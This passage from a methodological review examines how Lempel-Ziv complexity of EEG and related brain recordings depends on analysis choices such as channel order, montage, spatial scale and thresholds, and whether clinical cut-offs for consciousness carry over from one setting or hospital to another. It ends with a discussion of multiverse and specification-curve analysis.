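In a very long recording, the two kinds of LZ have a simple relation. If k channels have entropy rates h₁ to hₖ and share I bits of information per time step, then

single-channel LZ = (h₁ + ... + hₖ) / k

multichannel LZ = (h₁ + ... + hₖ − I) / k.

In the average-referenced version of the two-source example, two channels carry y and −y and the third carries x. The entropy rates are 1, 1 and 0, so single-channel LZ is 0.67. The second channel is fully predictable from the first, so I is 1 and multichannel LZ is 0.33.

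A drug can therefore raise single-channel LZ without changing multichannel LZ. If the entropy rate of each of two channels rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the information they share rises from 0 to 0.2, single-channel LZ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and multichannel LZ stays at 0.5. In scalp recordings, volume conduction also adds to this shared information.

Orłowski and Bola (2023), in *Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness*, computed single-channel and multichannel LZ from 62 EEG channels in 24 people who watched cartoons and listened to an audiobook. Each was presented in its original form, with three-second pieces in random order, or scrambled into noise. Single-channel LZ was higher for the original cartoon than for visual noise, but lower for the original audiobook than for auditory noise. This interaction between meaningfulness and sensory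 modality was significant for single-channel LZ (p < 0.001) but not for multichannel LZ (p = 0.095).

The single-channel and multichannel LZ results may not really conflict here, because multichannel LZ also showed the interaction in control analyses that removed artefacts by other methods. Both measures were higher for watching than for listening, and both were lower for the original audiobook than for rest. But only single-channel LZ was higher for the original cartoon than for rest.

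The psilocybin study found a similar difference in sensitivity. Multichannel LZ rose only when participants had their eyes closed, while single-channel LZ also rose at a few sites with their eyes open. In *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*, the increase was also clearest in single-channel LZ. These results suggest psychedelics mainly change variety over time, but testing single-channel LZ site by site also makes local effects easier to detect.

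The two measures agree better under anaesthesia. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* reports that multichannel LZ fell in rats under sevoflurane and returned to its waking level when the drug carbachol, delivered to the prefrontal cortex, woke them with the anaesthetic still running. LZ over the frontal and parietal areas alone changed in the same way.

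### The order of the channels

Multichannel LZ can depend on the order in which the analyst reads the channels. Suppose four electrodes give 1, 0, 1, 0 at each of two successive moments. Reading them in that order produces the string 10101010, which has three words (1 · 0 · 101010). Reading the first and third electrodes before the other two produces 11001100, which has four (1 · 10 · 01 · 100).

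Channel order would have no effect in an infinitely long recording, because the joint entropy of several channels is the same in any order. In a finite recording it can matter, particularly if the order depends on the data. Casali and colleagues' magnetic-pulse test sorts channels by how strongly they respond, which lowers complexity. Schartner and colleagues mention this sorting as one reason their scores for spontaneous EEG were much closer to those of random data than Casali and colleagues' scores were. Using a fixed order for all participants and states avoids the problem, and comparing scores across a few random orders would show how large it is.

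*Consciousness as a global property of brain dynamic activity* (Mateos, Wennberg and colleagues, 2017) used joint LZ, a version of LZ that doesn't depend on channel order. It treats the readings of all channels at one moment as a single letter. Two binary channels have four possible letters, and swapping the channels only renames them.

Mateos and colleagues applied joint LZ to synchrony instead of voltage. For each pair of channels, they measured how constant the phase difference was over a one-second moving window, then recorded a 1 if the value was above the average for surrogates and a 0 otherwise. Twenty channels have 190 pairs, which gives 2¹⁹⁰ (about 10⁵⁷) possible letters. The team used no more than 20 channels for this reason, but no recording is long enough to sample even that many letters. The measure works only because the one-second window makes synchrony change slowly, so successive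 letters often repeat. The measure therefore probably depends heavily on the window length.

Joint LZ fell during epileptic seizures and was lower in two comatose patients than in ten healthy people. In one patient, a seizure began about 320 seconds into the recording, but joint LZ at 5 Hz fell only at about 350 seconds, when the seizure spread widely and the patient lost consciousness. During sleep, joint LZ fell consistently only at low frequencies.

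In a patient with absence epilepsy, the fall was clearer with sensors over both hemispheres than with sensors over only the right one. It was also clearer in MEG than in intracranial recordings, which covered less of the brain. Mateos and colleagues take this as support for the idea that consciousness is a global property. The evidence is thin because the MEG and intracranial recordings came from different patients. Absence seizures also involve both hemispheres by definition, so a measure that covers both should respond more strongly whether or not consciousness is global.

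### The first principal component

Another way to get one string from many channels is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of channels with the most variance, using weights calculated from the data. *On the Operational Utility of Measures of Multichannel EEGs* used this method on ten channels from 13 healthy people, one of whom the team excluded as an outlier. The first component accounted for over 70 per cent of the variance. The team binarized 10,000 samples of it at the median and computed LZ.

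LZ was higher with the eyes open than closed, and it separated the two conditions better than three measures of integration did. The difference in LZ remained after the team filtered out 8–13 Hz, so the alpha rhythm can't fully explain it. With data from 12 people and ten electrodes, the team declined to speculate about why LZ performed better.

Variance is a questionable guide to which activity matters. In the two-source example, x has a variance of 4 and y a variance of 1. The first component is proportional to x and contains 80 per cent of the variance, so its LZ is close to the minimum and it omits y, the random source. If x shrank to ±0.8, the first component would become y and its LZ would rise to the maximum, although neither source's pattern had changed. Computing the weights once, from all states together, keeps them the same across states, but the component may then represent one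 state better than another.

### Reconstructing the sources

Source reconstruction tries to undo the mixing and estimate the activity at each place in the brain. The main difficulty, according to *BrainWave*, a paper on MEG software, is that many different arrangements of sources would produce the same field outside the head. The analyst therefore has to add assumptions, which affect LZ.

The psychedelic MEG study used a beamformer to estimate activity at 90 places in each brain. For each place, it calculates a weighted sum of the sensor signals that preserves activity from there and keeps the total variance as low as possible. This kind of source reconstruction is therefore another linear change of montage. It relies on an accurate model of the head and assumes that distant sources are largely uncorrelated. Slow waves in deep sleep or anaesthesia could violate that assumption because they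 synchronise distant regions.

The two-source example shows how accurate the reconstruction has to be. With a perfect model, half the difference between the electrodes is y, and its LZ is about 1. If a small error lets through 40 per cent of x, the estimate becomes y + 0.4x. The unwanted part is ±0.8, which is smaller than y's amplitude, so the string stays random. At 60 per cent, the unwanted part is ±1.2, which is larger than y's amplitude, so the string becomes periodic and LZ falls to the minimum. Real signals have a wider range of amplitudes, so the change would be more gradual.

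Beamformer weights also depend on the data. If they are calculated separately for drug and placebo, LZ can differ between the conditions because the weights differ. *Decoding the Self*, an MEG study of meditation, avoided this within a session by calculating the weights from the entire recording. The beamformer it used for spectral power produced no time course, so it had to use a different one for LZ. Its power and LZ results therefore come from different reconstructions of the same brain activity.

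Trujillo and colleagues tested how well scalp recordings reflect known sources, again using their own measures instead of LZ. They simulated 40 sources at the back of the brain, with 148 more as background, and varied how strongly the 40 depended on one another. With all four references, scalp complexity changed in the same direction as source complexity when dependence was strong, but the relation was distorted when dependence was weak. Making the 40 sources stronger tended to raise source complexity but lowered scalp complexity, and this reversal disappeared when they removed the background. The Laplacian was the most accurate reference, but scalp values were always much higher than source values.

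The same kind of simulation would work for LZ. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues computed LZ in a whole-brain model and in EEG under ketamine, propofol and xenon (*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, 2025). In the model, they binarized the firing rates of simulated regions at a fixed threshold, so the model and EEG values describe different observables. Passing the simulated activity through a head model before computing LZ would make the values more comparable.

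### From single neurons to brain regions

Every scalp electrode sums the activity of very many neurons, and a sum can be much simpler or more complex than its parts. Suppose one neuron fires at random and another fires exactly when the first is silent. Each has the maximum LZ, but their sum is always 1, which has the minimum LZ.

In *Sleep disrupts complex spiking dynamics in the neocortex and hippocampus*, González, Cavelli and colleagues (2023) compared several scales in rats. They analysed about 1,600 neurons from 15 animals, with roughly 50 recorded at a time, along with the local field potential (the voltage near a group of neurons inside the brain). During slow-wave sleep, LZ, sample entropy and permutation entropy of the field potential were all lower than in waking or REM sleep, and the neurons' joint activity was more repetitive. Individual neurons showed no common trend, with some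 becoming more complex during sleep and others less.

To connect the scales, the team built an artificial field potential from the spikes alone, adding an exponentially fading pulse for each spike and averaging over all neurons. This signal also had lower LZ in slow-wave sleep. Muscle activity and volume conduction can't explain this, since the signal contained neither.

González and colleagues attribute the fall to DOWN states, periods of at least 50 milliseconds in which nearly all neurons are silent. When they excluded these periods, slow-wave sleep became about as complex as waking. This fits the finding that single neurons showed no common trend, because a shared silence affects the sum much more than a neuron that is usually silent. However, the jumps where the remaining pieces join could raise LZ by themselves. Removing randomly chosen periods of the same length would test how much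 of the recovery comes from the cutting. The study examined sleep, and anaesthetics may affect neurons differently.

Functional MRI is at the other end of the range. *Consciousness & Brain Functional Complexity in Propofol Anaesthesia* found that LZ of the blood-oxygen signal fell as propofol sedation deepened. The average fall was 0.029 in each of two datasets, from waking to moderate sedation in one and from waking to deep sedation in the other, with a spread about as large as the fall. Blood oxygen changes over seconds, too slowly to follow individual silences of 50 milliseconds, so LZ may fall for different reasons at the two scales.

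LZ can also change systematically with scale. Montoya and colleagues replaced blocks of a correlated binary string with their rounded averages and repeated this with larger and larger blocks. Autocorrelation and LZ changed together, and they expect the string to become incompressible once the blocks exceed the distance over which symbols are correlated. They note that the method also applies to spatial arrays. Measuring a brain recording's LZ at several levels of spatial averaging would therefore be more informative than measuring it at one, because it would show how far correlations extend.

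No spatial scale seems privileged on this evidence. Single neurons are closer to the causes of the signal, but González and colleagues found a consistent effect only when they combined neurons. Whole-brain recordings suit theories in which consciousness is global, but the size of an fMRI region or the spacing of electrodes depends on the equipment and the analyst's choices. LZ can be computed on any string, so it can't show which scale is right, but a theory of consciousness could if it specified which units have to be in many different states, and why those units rather than smaller or larger ones.

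Without such a theory, the claim that "brain complexity falls in sleep" is incomplete unless it names the observable, such as the multichannel LZ of 25 scalp channels after a surface Laplacian. In these rats, the claim holds for field potentials and neuronal populations, but not for every individual neuron.

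## Which clinical findings survive a change of settings

When a team changes its threshold or filter and reports that its finding "still holds", it may mean only that the direction of a group difference is unchanged, so that anaesthetised people still score lower on average than awake ones. It may also mean that the size of the difference is unchanged, or that the same cut-off still classifies individual patients correctly. Researchers mostly test the direction, but a doctor interpreting a single recording from one patient needs a cut-off that still works.

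The invented scores below show how a cut-off can stop working when the settings change, even if the direction of the finding stays the same. A team chose the cut-off of 0.51 under settings A, then analysed the same six recordings under settings B and C.

| Patient | State | Settings A | Settings B | Settings C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | conscious | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 2 | conscious | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
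| 3 | conscious | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 4 | unconscious | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 5 | unconscious | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 6 | unconscious | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Difference between group averages | | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Correct with a cut-off of 0.51 | | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The conscious patients score higher on average under all three settings. Under B, the old cut-off labels all three unconscious patients as conscious, but a new one at about 0.78 would separate the groups perfectly. Under C, the groups overlap, so no cut-off separates them.

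### Other settings for the same anaesthetic

In their isoflurane study, Mashour and colleagues used other thresholds to check the direction of the effect. The pattern was also similar when they changed how they generated random strings for the divisor and when they tried other parameters for permutation entropy.

The team reports the size of the fall in LZ only for the original settings, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.231 to 0.285. This interval covers the uncertainty from studying only 30 people, but not from the choice of settings. The team also didn't test a cut-off. The LZ classifier's failure with people who were awake but paralysed showed that a cut-off is the most fragile of the three.

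When the volunteers stopped responding, permutation entropy fell at the front of the head but did not change significantly at the back. During deep anaesthesia it was lower in both regions, by 0.160 at the front and 0.110 at the back.

### Minimally conscious or unresponsive

The minimally conscious state and unresponsive wakefulness syndrome are harder to tell apart, because both groups have severe brain injuries and the behavioural signs that separate them are small. *EEG complexity correlates with residual consciousness level of disorders of consciousness* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of LZ on the same recordings from 14 minimally conscious patients, 11 unresponsive patients and a group of healthy controls. For ordinary LZ, each ten-second epoch was binarized at its median, while permutation LZ used the six rank-order patterns of three samples. The rest of the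 preprocessing was identical, so the comparison isolates the effect of symbolization.

The team compared both measures with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a bedside test of behaviour scored from 0 to 23. Clinicians repeated the test five times within a week and based the diagnosis on each patient's best result.

| | Ordinary LZ | Permutation LZ |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 0.395 | 0.913 |
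| Minimally conscious | 0.269 | 0.857 |
| Unresponsive | 0.212 | 0.806 |
| p-value, minimally conscious against unresponsive | 0.355 | 0.001 |
| Correlation with the behavioural scale | 0.24 (p = 0.25) | 0.54 (p = 0.005) |

The direction was the same in both versions, but only permutation LZ separated the two patient groups significantly. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is the more sensitive measure, and argue that a single threshold discards the fast, small variations in the signal. Their conclusion is plausible, but 25 patients are too few to establish it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap widely, running from about −0.17 to 0.58 and from 0.18 to 0.77. The gaps between the patient groups are about 1.0 and 1.4 standard deviations, so the two measures differ less than the p-values suggest.

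Liu and colleagues report no classification accuracy. If the scores in each patient group follow a bell curve and the cut-off is halfway between the two group averages, permutation LZ would misclassify about a quarter of the patients and ordinary LZ nearly 30 per cent. The error rate would probably be higher for new patients, because this cut-off is fitted to the same 25 people it classifies.

The permutation scores also look too high for the published definition. Each pattern shares two of its three samples with the next one, so only three of the six symbols can follow any given symbol. In a long recording, this limits the score to log 3 / log 6, or 0.61. Short epochs inflate the score, but an epoch of 5,000 samples is unlikely to raise it to 0.91. The analysis may include a step that the article doesn't describe. The ranking of the groups could still be right, but another hospital could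 not reproduce the values or use a cut-off based on them.

All 25 patients had a traumatic injury or a stroke, the causes for which the 260-patient Paris study found a relation between LZ and diagnosis. The two studies' results are therefore consistent, but neither supports using LZ in patients whose brains were deprived of oxygen. Liu and colleagues also cite *Entropy Metrics Correlating with Higher Residual Functioning*, which found a difference in LZ between minimally conscious and unresponsive patients only in the theta band.

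### From one hospital to another

The largest test of whether EEG markers carry over to other hospitals used 327 recordings from Paris and Liège. In *Robust EEG-based cross-site and cross-protocol classification of states of consciousness*, Engemann, Raimondo and colleagues (2018) used 28 markers to distinguish minimally conscious from unresponsive patients. The markers included permutation entropy, an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, band power and connectivity. The hospitals used different equipment, and patients listened to sequences of sounds in Paris but rested in Liège. The Liège patients were on average almost three years past their injury, compared with about four months in the first of two Paris groups.

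The team trained a classifier that combines many decision trees and measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen minimally conscious patient scores higher than a randomly chosen unresponsive one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier had an AUC of 0.73 when trained on the first Paris group and tested on the second, and 0.78 when trained in Paris and tested in Liège.

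Changing the number and position of electrodes or the number of epochs barely affected this classifier, which combines the markers, but it significantly changed the values and performance of the individual markers. Single markers worked to some extent on new patients, but the combination always performed better, and its advantage grew as the team made the markers less stable.

This is good evidence that the direction of the difference survives a change of hospital. It is little evidence that a cut-off would also survive, because the AUC depends only on how the patients rank. If a different amplifier added 0.2 to everyone's score, the AUC would stay the same but the old cut-offs would be wrong. Engemann and colleagues also computed the markers with the same software at both sites, so they did not test what happens when hospitals choose their own thresholds and filters.

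### How much LZ varies within a person

A cut-off can also fail under fixed settings if people vary too much. Patel's recordings over several days allow a direct comparison between this variation and the effect of sleep.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average LZ, awake | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Average LZ, deep non-REM sleep | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Difference | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation of ten-second waking segments | 0.10 | 0.08 |
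| Range of daily waking averages | 0.65–0.70 | 0.63–0.65 |

The difference between waking and deep sleep is several times larger than the differences between days, so its direction is reliable when an analyst averages over many hours. Shorter samples are less reliable because some five-minute waking averages were as low as 0.19 in one person and 0.27 in the other, far below the averages for deep sleep. These low values were rare, and loose electrodes or movement may have caused some of them, but a clinician with only five minutes of data might not recognise one.

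The two people would also need different cut-offs. The midpoint between waking and deep-sleep scores is about 0.60 for person 1 and 0.55 for person 2. If the scores follow bell curves, person 2's cut-off would label roughly a quarter of person 1's deep sleep as waking, and person 1's cut-off would label almost 30 per cent of person 2's waking segments as sleep.

Uudeberg, Päeske and colleagues (2025), in *Individual stability of single-channel EEG measures over one year in healthy adults*, found similar differences between people under much more controlled conditions. Nine healthy men came to the laboratory about every four weeks for a year, in the morning before eating, and rested with their eyes closed. At one electrode over the parietal cortex, the men's yearly averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.65, while the standard deviation of each man's 12 values was only 0.01 to 0.05.

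The spread of 0.22 among these healthy, awake men is larger than the difference between waking and deep sleep in either of Patel's participants. The settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a person's own earlier recording is a much better reference than a population average.

Uudeberg and colleagues describe LZ as having excellent reliability, with an intraclass correlation (the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between people) of at least 0.967 at every electrode. But this figure is for the average of all 12 recordings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it implies about 0.71 for one recording, almost the same as the 0.70 in an earlier study of 15 older people, which Uudeberg and colleagues present as a lower result. The single-recording figure is more relevant to a clinic, which would usually have only one recording. The 0.71 is for the least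 reliable electrode, and most electrodes did better.

Reliability also depends on the frequency band. *Reliability and state-dependency of EEG connectivity, complexity and network characteristics* (Dominicus, Lodema and colleagues, 2025) tested permutation entropy, not LZ, in 42 healthy adults twice, six weeks apart. Reliability at the scalp was good in the theta and alpha bands (0.76 to 0.90), moderate in the beta band and poor in the delta band (below 0.50). The team found the same ranking in 24 people when it compared rest with the eyes-open pauses in a listening task. The poor delta result matters because delta waves change a great deal in deep sleep and anaesthesia. But healthy, awake adults have little delta activity, and the measure may be more reliable in patients who have a lot of it.

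Few other studies have repeated such measurements, and all those covered in the 2023 review *Stability, change, and reliable individual differences in electroencephalography measures* tested adults. The aperiodic slope, the main alternative to LZ, isn't obviously more stable. *State sensitivity and five-year longitudinal stability of resting-state EEG biomarker candidates* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.67 for it over five years, compared with 0.84 for relative alpha power. The slope also changed when people opened their eyes.

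### Why a published cut-off doesn't transfer

Differences in settings come on top of these differences between people. The averages below all come from papers that report a normalised LZ.

| Study | People and state | Average LZ |
|---|---|---|
| Halder and colleagues | volunteers, awake and not paralysed | 0.84 |
| Patel | two people, awake in daily life | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Halder and colleagues | volunteers, sedated and paralysed | 0.55 |
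| Uudeberg and colleagues | nine healthy men, awake | 0.54 |
| Patel | two people, deep non-REM sleep | 0.52 and 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues | healthy controls, awake | 0.40 |

Within each study that compared states, LZ was lower in sleep, sedation or brain injury than in normal waking. Across studies, however, Liu and colleagues' healthy, awake controls scored lower than Patel's participants did in deep sleep. The ratio of sampling rate to filter limit probably explains much of this difference. Liu and colleagues kept frequencies up to 45 Hz and sampled 500 times a second, so neighbouring samples were very similar. Uudeberg and colleagues kept almost the same frequencies but sampled only 200 times a second.

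### Grading the main contrasts

The grades below combine these results with those on filters, muscle activity and montage. They measure the strength of the evidence that a finding survives a change of settings, so a weak grade doesn't mean the finding is false.

| Contrast | Direction | Size | One cut-off for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking and deep anaesthesia with propofol or isoflurane | strong | weak | fails in paralysed people |
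| Waking and deep non-REM sleep | strong for broadband signals | moderate | weak |
| REM and non-REM sleep | moderate | weak | not shown |
| Psychedelic and placebo | moderate for LSD, weaker for psilocybin | weak | not shown |
| Minimally conscious and unresponsive | weak to moderate | weak | not shown |

Measured complexity falls under deep anaesthesia with different thresholds and montages, and in recordings from the surface of the brain. The size of the fall is much less certain because muscle activity accounted for most of it in the paralysis experiment. Ketamine is a separate case because the direction of its effect depends on the dose and the frequency range.

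Recordings from electrodes inside animals' brains support the finding that complexity falls in deep sleep. The fall may not hold in a narrow frequency band, as happened at 30–45 Hz. REM sleep scores higher than deep non-REM sleep in broadband recordings, but in Patel's data it scored about the same as the lighter N2 stage. Both stages averaged 0.57 in one person, and they averaged 0.51 and 0.50 in the other.

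The two analyses that found a rise under LSD probably share recordings, and the rise is also small. Mediano and colleagues found a rise of 0.047, about a fifth of the range among Uudeberg and colleagues' healthy men, so no one could tell from a single recording whether someone had taken LSD.

The contrast between minimally conscious and unresponsive patients has the weakest support, although it matters most for diagnosis. Its direction depends on the cause of the injury, and its statistical significance depends on the choice of symbols or frequency band. Combining LZ with other markers seems more promising than looking for better LZ settings.

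### A procedure with a fixed cut-off

The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which developed from Casali and colleagues' magnetic-pulse test, has a cut-off for individual patients. Software averages the EEG responses to repeated pulses and estimates the activity of sources across the cortex. It marks a source as 1 at each moment when its response clearly exceeds its activity before the pulse, and as 0 otherwise. The normalised LZ of the resulting grid of sources and times is close to 0 for a simple response and closer to 1 for a complex one.

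In 2016, Casarotto's group set the PCI cut-off at 0.31, using 150 people who could confirm, immediately or later, whether they had been conscious. This cut-off classified all of them correctly. Patients who can't report their experience are a harder test. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues applied PCI to minimally conscious patients, some of whom had strong delta and very little alpha activity in their spontaneous EEG. PCI indicated a capacity for consciousness in every patient.

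This suggests that PCI rarely misses consciousness in such patients. It doesn't show how often PCI wrongly indicates consciousness, because all the patients had behavioural signs of awareness. The team compared PCI with the power spectrum, not with spontaneous LZ. Recordings with strong delta waves usually have low LZ too, so spontaneous LZ might well have missed some of these patients, but this comparison can't confirm that.

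PCI's cut-off works partly because every laboratory is supposed to use the same procedure. PCI is still based on the LZ complexity of a binary string, so a different filter or source model could shift its values too. Replacing the magnetic pulse creates a new test, and there is no reason to expect the cut-off of 0.31 to apply to it. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* describes a version that uses a sudden change in a background sound, such as rain mixing with bubbling water. It distinguished 12 unresponsive patients from 12 who were minimally conscious or had recovered further. Because a sound has to pass through the ear and the auditory pathway before it reaches the cortex, the team had to screen the patients' ears first.

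Spontaneous and evoked complexity can also change independently. Low-dose ketamine, for example, raised only spontaneous complexity. The success of PCI, which measures evoked complexity, is therefore not evidence for a cut-off on spontaneous LZ.

### What a hospital would need to fix

A hospital that wanted to use spontaneous LZ would have to standardise it as strictly as PCI. At a minimum, the protocol would have to specify:

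- the amplifier, electrode positions and reference
- whether the patient's eyes are open, and which sedatives or paralysing drugs are allowed
- the filter, sampling rate and epoch length
- the threshold, parsing algorithm and divisor, in one fixed version of the software
- the rule for discarding bad epochs and averaging the rest

Hospitals could easily overlook the last item. Liu and colleagues had an expert choose 25 epochs per patient by eye, but they recommend automatic selection for clinical use. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* averaged only the LZ values between the 25th and 75th percentiles, to limit the effect of outliers. This trimming would raise the score in data like Patel's, where the outliers are mostly low.

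The hospital would also have to decide how large a change is meaningful. For the steadiest of Uudeberg and colleagues' participants, with a standard deviation of 0.01, two recordings should differ by less than 0.03 about 95 per cent of the time. For the most variable, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit is 0.14. A fall of 0.10 would therefore be unusual only in the first man, and the hospital would need several recordings of a patient to learn how much that patient's values normally vary.

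It would make sense only then to choose a cut-off at one hospital and test it, unchanged, at another. The second hospital should report results by cause of injury and report both kinds of error separately, because mistaking a conscious patient for an unconscious one could contribute to a decision to withdraw life support.

Lempel-Ziv and entropy estimates are easier to use for monitoring anaesthesia than for diagnosing brain injury, because staff can record a patient's waking baseline before an operation. A patient who arrives unconscious after a cardiac arrest usually has no earlier EEG to compare with. Even with a waking baseline, a paralysing drug would lower the score during anaesthesia, so staff would need a second baseline or a measure that muscle activity doesn't affect.

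## Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

Most robustness checks on LZ change one setting at a time, so they can miss settings that matter only in combination. For example, a finding might hold with an amplitude threshold at 250 samples a second and with a median threshold at 100, but fail with an amplitude threshold at 100. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run the same test under every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. Each combination is a pipeline, a complete series of steps from raw recording to result. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, after using data on fertility, religiosity and political attitudes to show that a single processed version of a dataset can mislead.

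A specification curve plots all the results in order of size, with marks under each one to show which choices produced it. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) combined this plot with a significance test for the whole set of results. According to the entry *Specification Curve Analysis* in FORRT's open-science glossary, the method differs from a multiverse analysis in its plot and its use of inferential statistics. In practice the two methods overlap, and many teams use a specification curve to display a multiverse.

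In a many-analysts study, independent teams receive the same data and hypotheses, and each uses the pipeline it thinks best. Trübutschek, Yang and colleagues argue in *EEGManyPipelines* that permuting settings can produce pipelines no researcher would use, which a many-analysts study avoids. But any two teams usually differ in many choices at once, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of one choice.

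### Counting the pipelines for LZ

Even a modest multiverse for LZ is large. All the options below come from published studies.

| Choice | Options | Pipelines so far |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | voltage or Hilbert amplitude, each with a mean or median threshold | 4 |
| Epoch length | 2, 5 or 10 seconds | 12 |
| Sampling rate | 100, 250 or 500 samples a second | 36 |
| Reference | linked mastoids, average or surface Laplacian | 108 |
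| Filter | 1–30 Hz or 1–45 Hz | 216 |
| Divisor | n/log₂ n, shuffled copies or phase-randomised surrogates | 648 |

Adding a choice between single-channel and multichannel LZ, two parsing algorithms and two ways of removing artefacts would multiply the total by eight, to 5,184.

Options that make sense separately may not make sense together. *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), therefore advises researchers to judge whole pipelines. For example, if the second filter range were 1–70 Hz, 108 of the 648 pipelines would combine it with a rate of 100 samples a second, which can represent only frequencies below 50 Hz. Removing those pipelines would leave 540.

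When a multiverse is too large to compute in full, researchers can run a sample of it. *Lost in a Large EEG Multiverse* (2025) tested this with 528 pipelines that predicted extraversion from brain responses during an emotion task. It compared three samples of 26 pipelines, drawn at random, by stratified sampling and by active learning, in which an algorithm uses the results so far to choose what to run next. The active learning sample came closest to the median of the full set. The test covered only one dataset and one outcome, so active learning may not be the best method for LZ. A random sample of 32 of the 648 LZ pipelines would estimate a true share of 80 per cent to within about 14 percentage points. LZ is quick enough to compute that running all 648 seems better.

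### Testing the whole curve

Suppose each volunteer is recorded once awake and once under anaesthesia. For every pipeline, the analyst subtracts each volunteer's anaesthesia score from their waking score and averages the differences. In a real study, the analyst would also divide this average by the spread between volunteers, because pipelines put LZ on different scales.

If the state made no difference, the labels "awake" and "anaesthetised" would be interchangeable. The analyst can therefore swap the two labels for a random selection of volunteers, rerun every pipeline and repeat this many times. Every pipeline has to use the same swaps, so that the shuffled results depend on one another in the same way as the real ones.

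For example, three volunteers have differences of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.08 in pipeline A, and 0.05, −0.01 and 0.05 in pipeline B.

| Volunteer with swapped labels | Average, pipeline A | Average, pipeline B | Median of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the real data) | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| first | 0.013 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
| second | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.038 |
| third | 0.027 | −0.003 | 0.012 |

Swapping the labels for two or all three volunteers gives the same four medians with the opposite sign. Of the eight possible labellings, two have a median at least 0.055 away from zero, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. This is the lowest p-value possible with three volunteers, no matter how many pipelines are added. With seven volunteers, as in the propofol study, there are 128 labellings and the lowest possible p-value is 0.016.

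Besides the median, Simonsohn and colleagues report the share of results that point in the majority direction and the share that both point that way and are statistically significant. They demonstrated the test on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 reasonable analyses, 1,704 pointed in the predicted direction, but similar agreement was fairly common when the names were shuffled (p = 0.156). Only 37 of the analyses were significant, and 425 of 500 shuffled datasets had at least that many.

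The team also re-analysed an experiment that sent employers fictitious job applications. Applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls in all 90 analyses. The difference was significant in 85 of them, far more than in the shuffled data (p < 0.002).

The test assumes that the labels are interchangeable when there is no effect. If every volunteer is awake first and anaesthetised second, muscle relaxation or a slow change in the electrodes could produce a small p-value by itself. A test of all 648 pipelines can show that two sets of recordings differ, but not why they differ.

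### Why 648 results are not 648 pieces of evidence

All the pipelines use the same people. If some volunteers happened to be drowsy during the waking recording, their scores would be too low in nearly every pipeline. A standard formula gives the number of independent results that would be as informative as k correlated ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the chance errors of different pipelines. With k = 648 and a ρ of 0.8, chosen for illustration, the effective number is 1.25. The whole multiverse would then reduce chance error hardly more than a single pipeline does, and recording more people would help far more than adding pipelines.

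The share of significant results also depends on which options the team included. If 90 per cent of the Laplacian pipelines give significant results, but only 40 per cent do with either of the other two references, the overall share is 57 per cent. Adding a second version of the Laplacian with the same results raises it to 65 per cent without any new data. For this reason, Short and colleagues warn against treating a result as more likely to be true because more pipelines produce it.

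### What these methods have found in EEG

In EEGManyPipelines, the largest many-analysts study of EEG, 168 teams with 396 researchers from 37 countries analysed the same unpublished recordings of 33 people who viewed pictures and decided whether they had seen each one before. According to the final report, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *EEGManyPipelines*, no two teams used the same pipeline. On hypotheses about the average brain response to a picture, the teams agreed 76.9 per cent of the time on average. If this figure is the share of teams in the majority, nearly one team in four reached the opposite conclusion.

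The choice of reference and the cut-off of the high-pass filter predicted how large a difference a team found between conditions, and both settings also affect LZ. Teams that used a more unusual order of steps tended to find weaker effects, but this doesn't show that their pipelines were worse, because no one knows the true size of the effects. The 76.9 per cent can't serve as an estimate for LZ, because averaging the response over many pictures cancels much of the noise, whereas noise can add to the patterns that LZ counts in every string.

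A multiverse analysis of the theta/beta ratio is more relevant to LZ because the ratio is already in clinical use. It divides EEG power in the theta band by that in the beta band, and US regulators have approved it as an aid to diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis*, Strzelczyk, Vetsch and Langer (2026) compared children and young people with and without ADHD in 576 pipelines. Their main sample had 1,122 people after exclusions, and they repeated the analysis in a second sample.

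None of the 576 pipelines showed a significant overall difference between the inattentive type of ADHD and healthy controls, and 11 showed one between the combined type and controls. Because the model included interactions with gender, these figures apply to boys. Significant results were more common for interactions, in which the difference between groups depended on age, gender or the frequency of a person's alpha rhythm.

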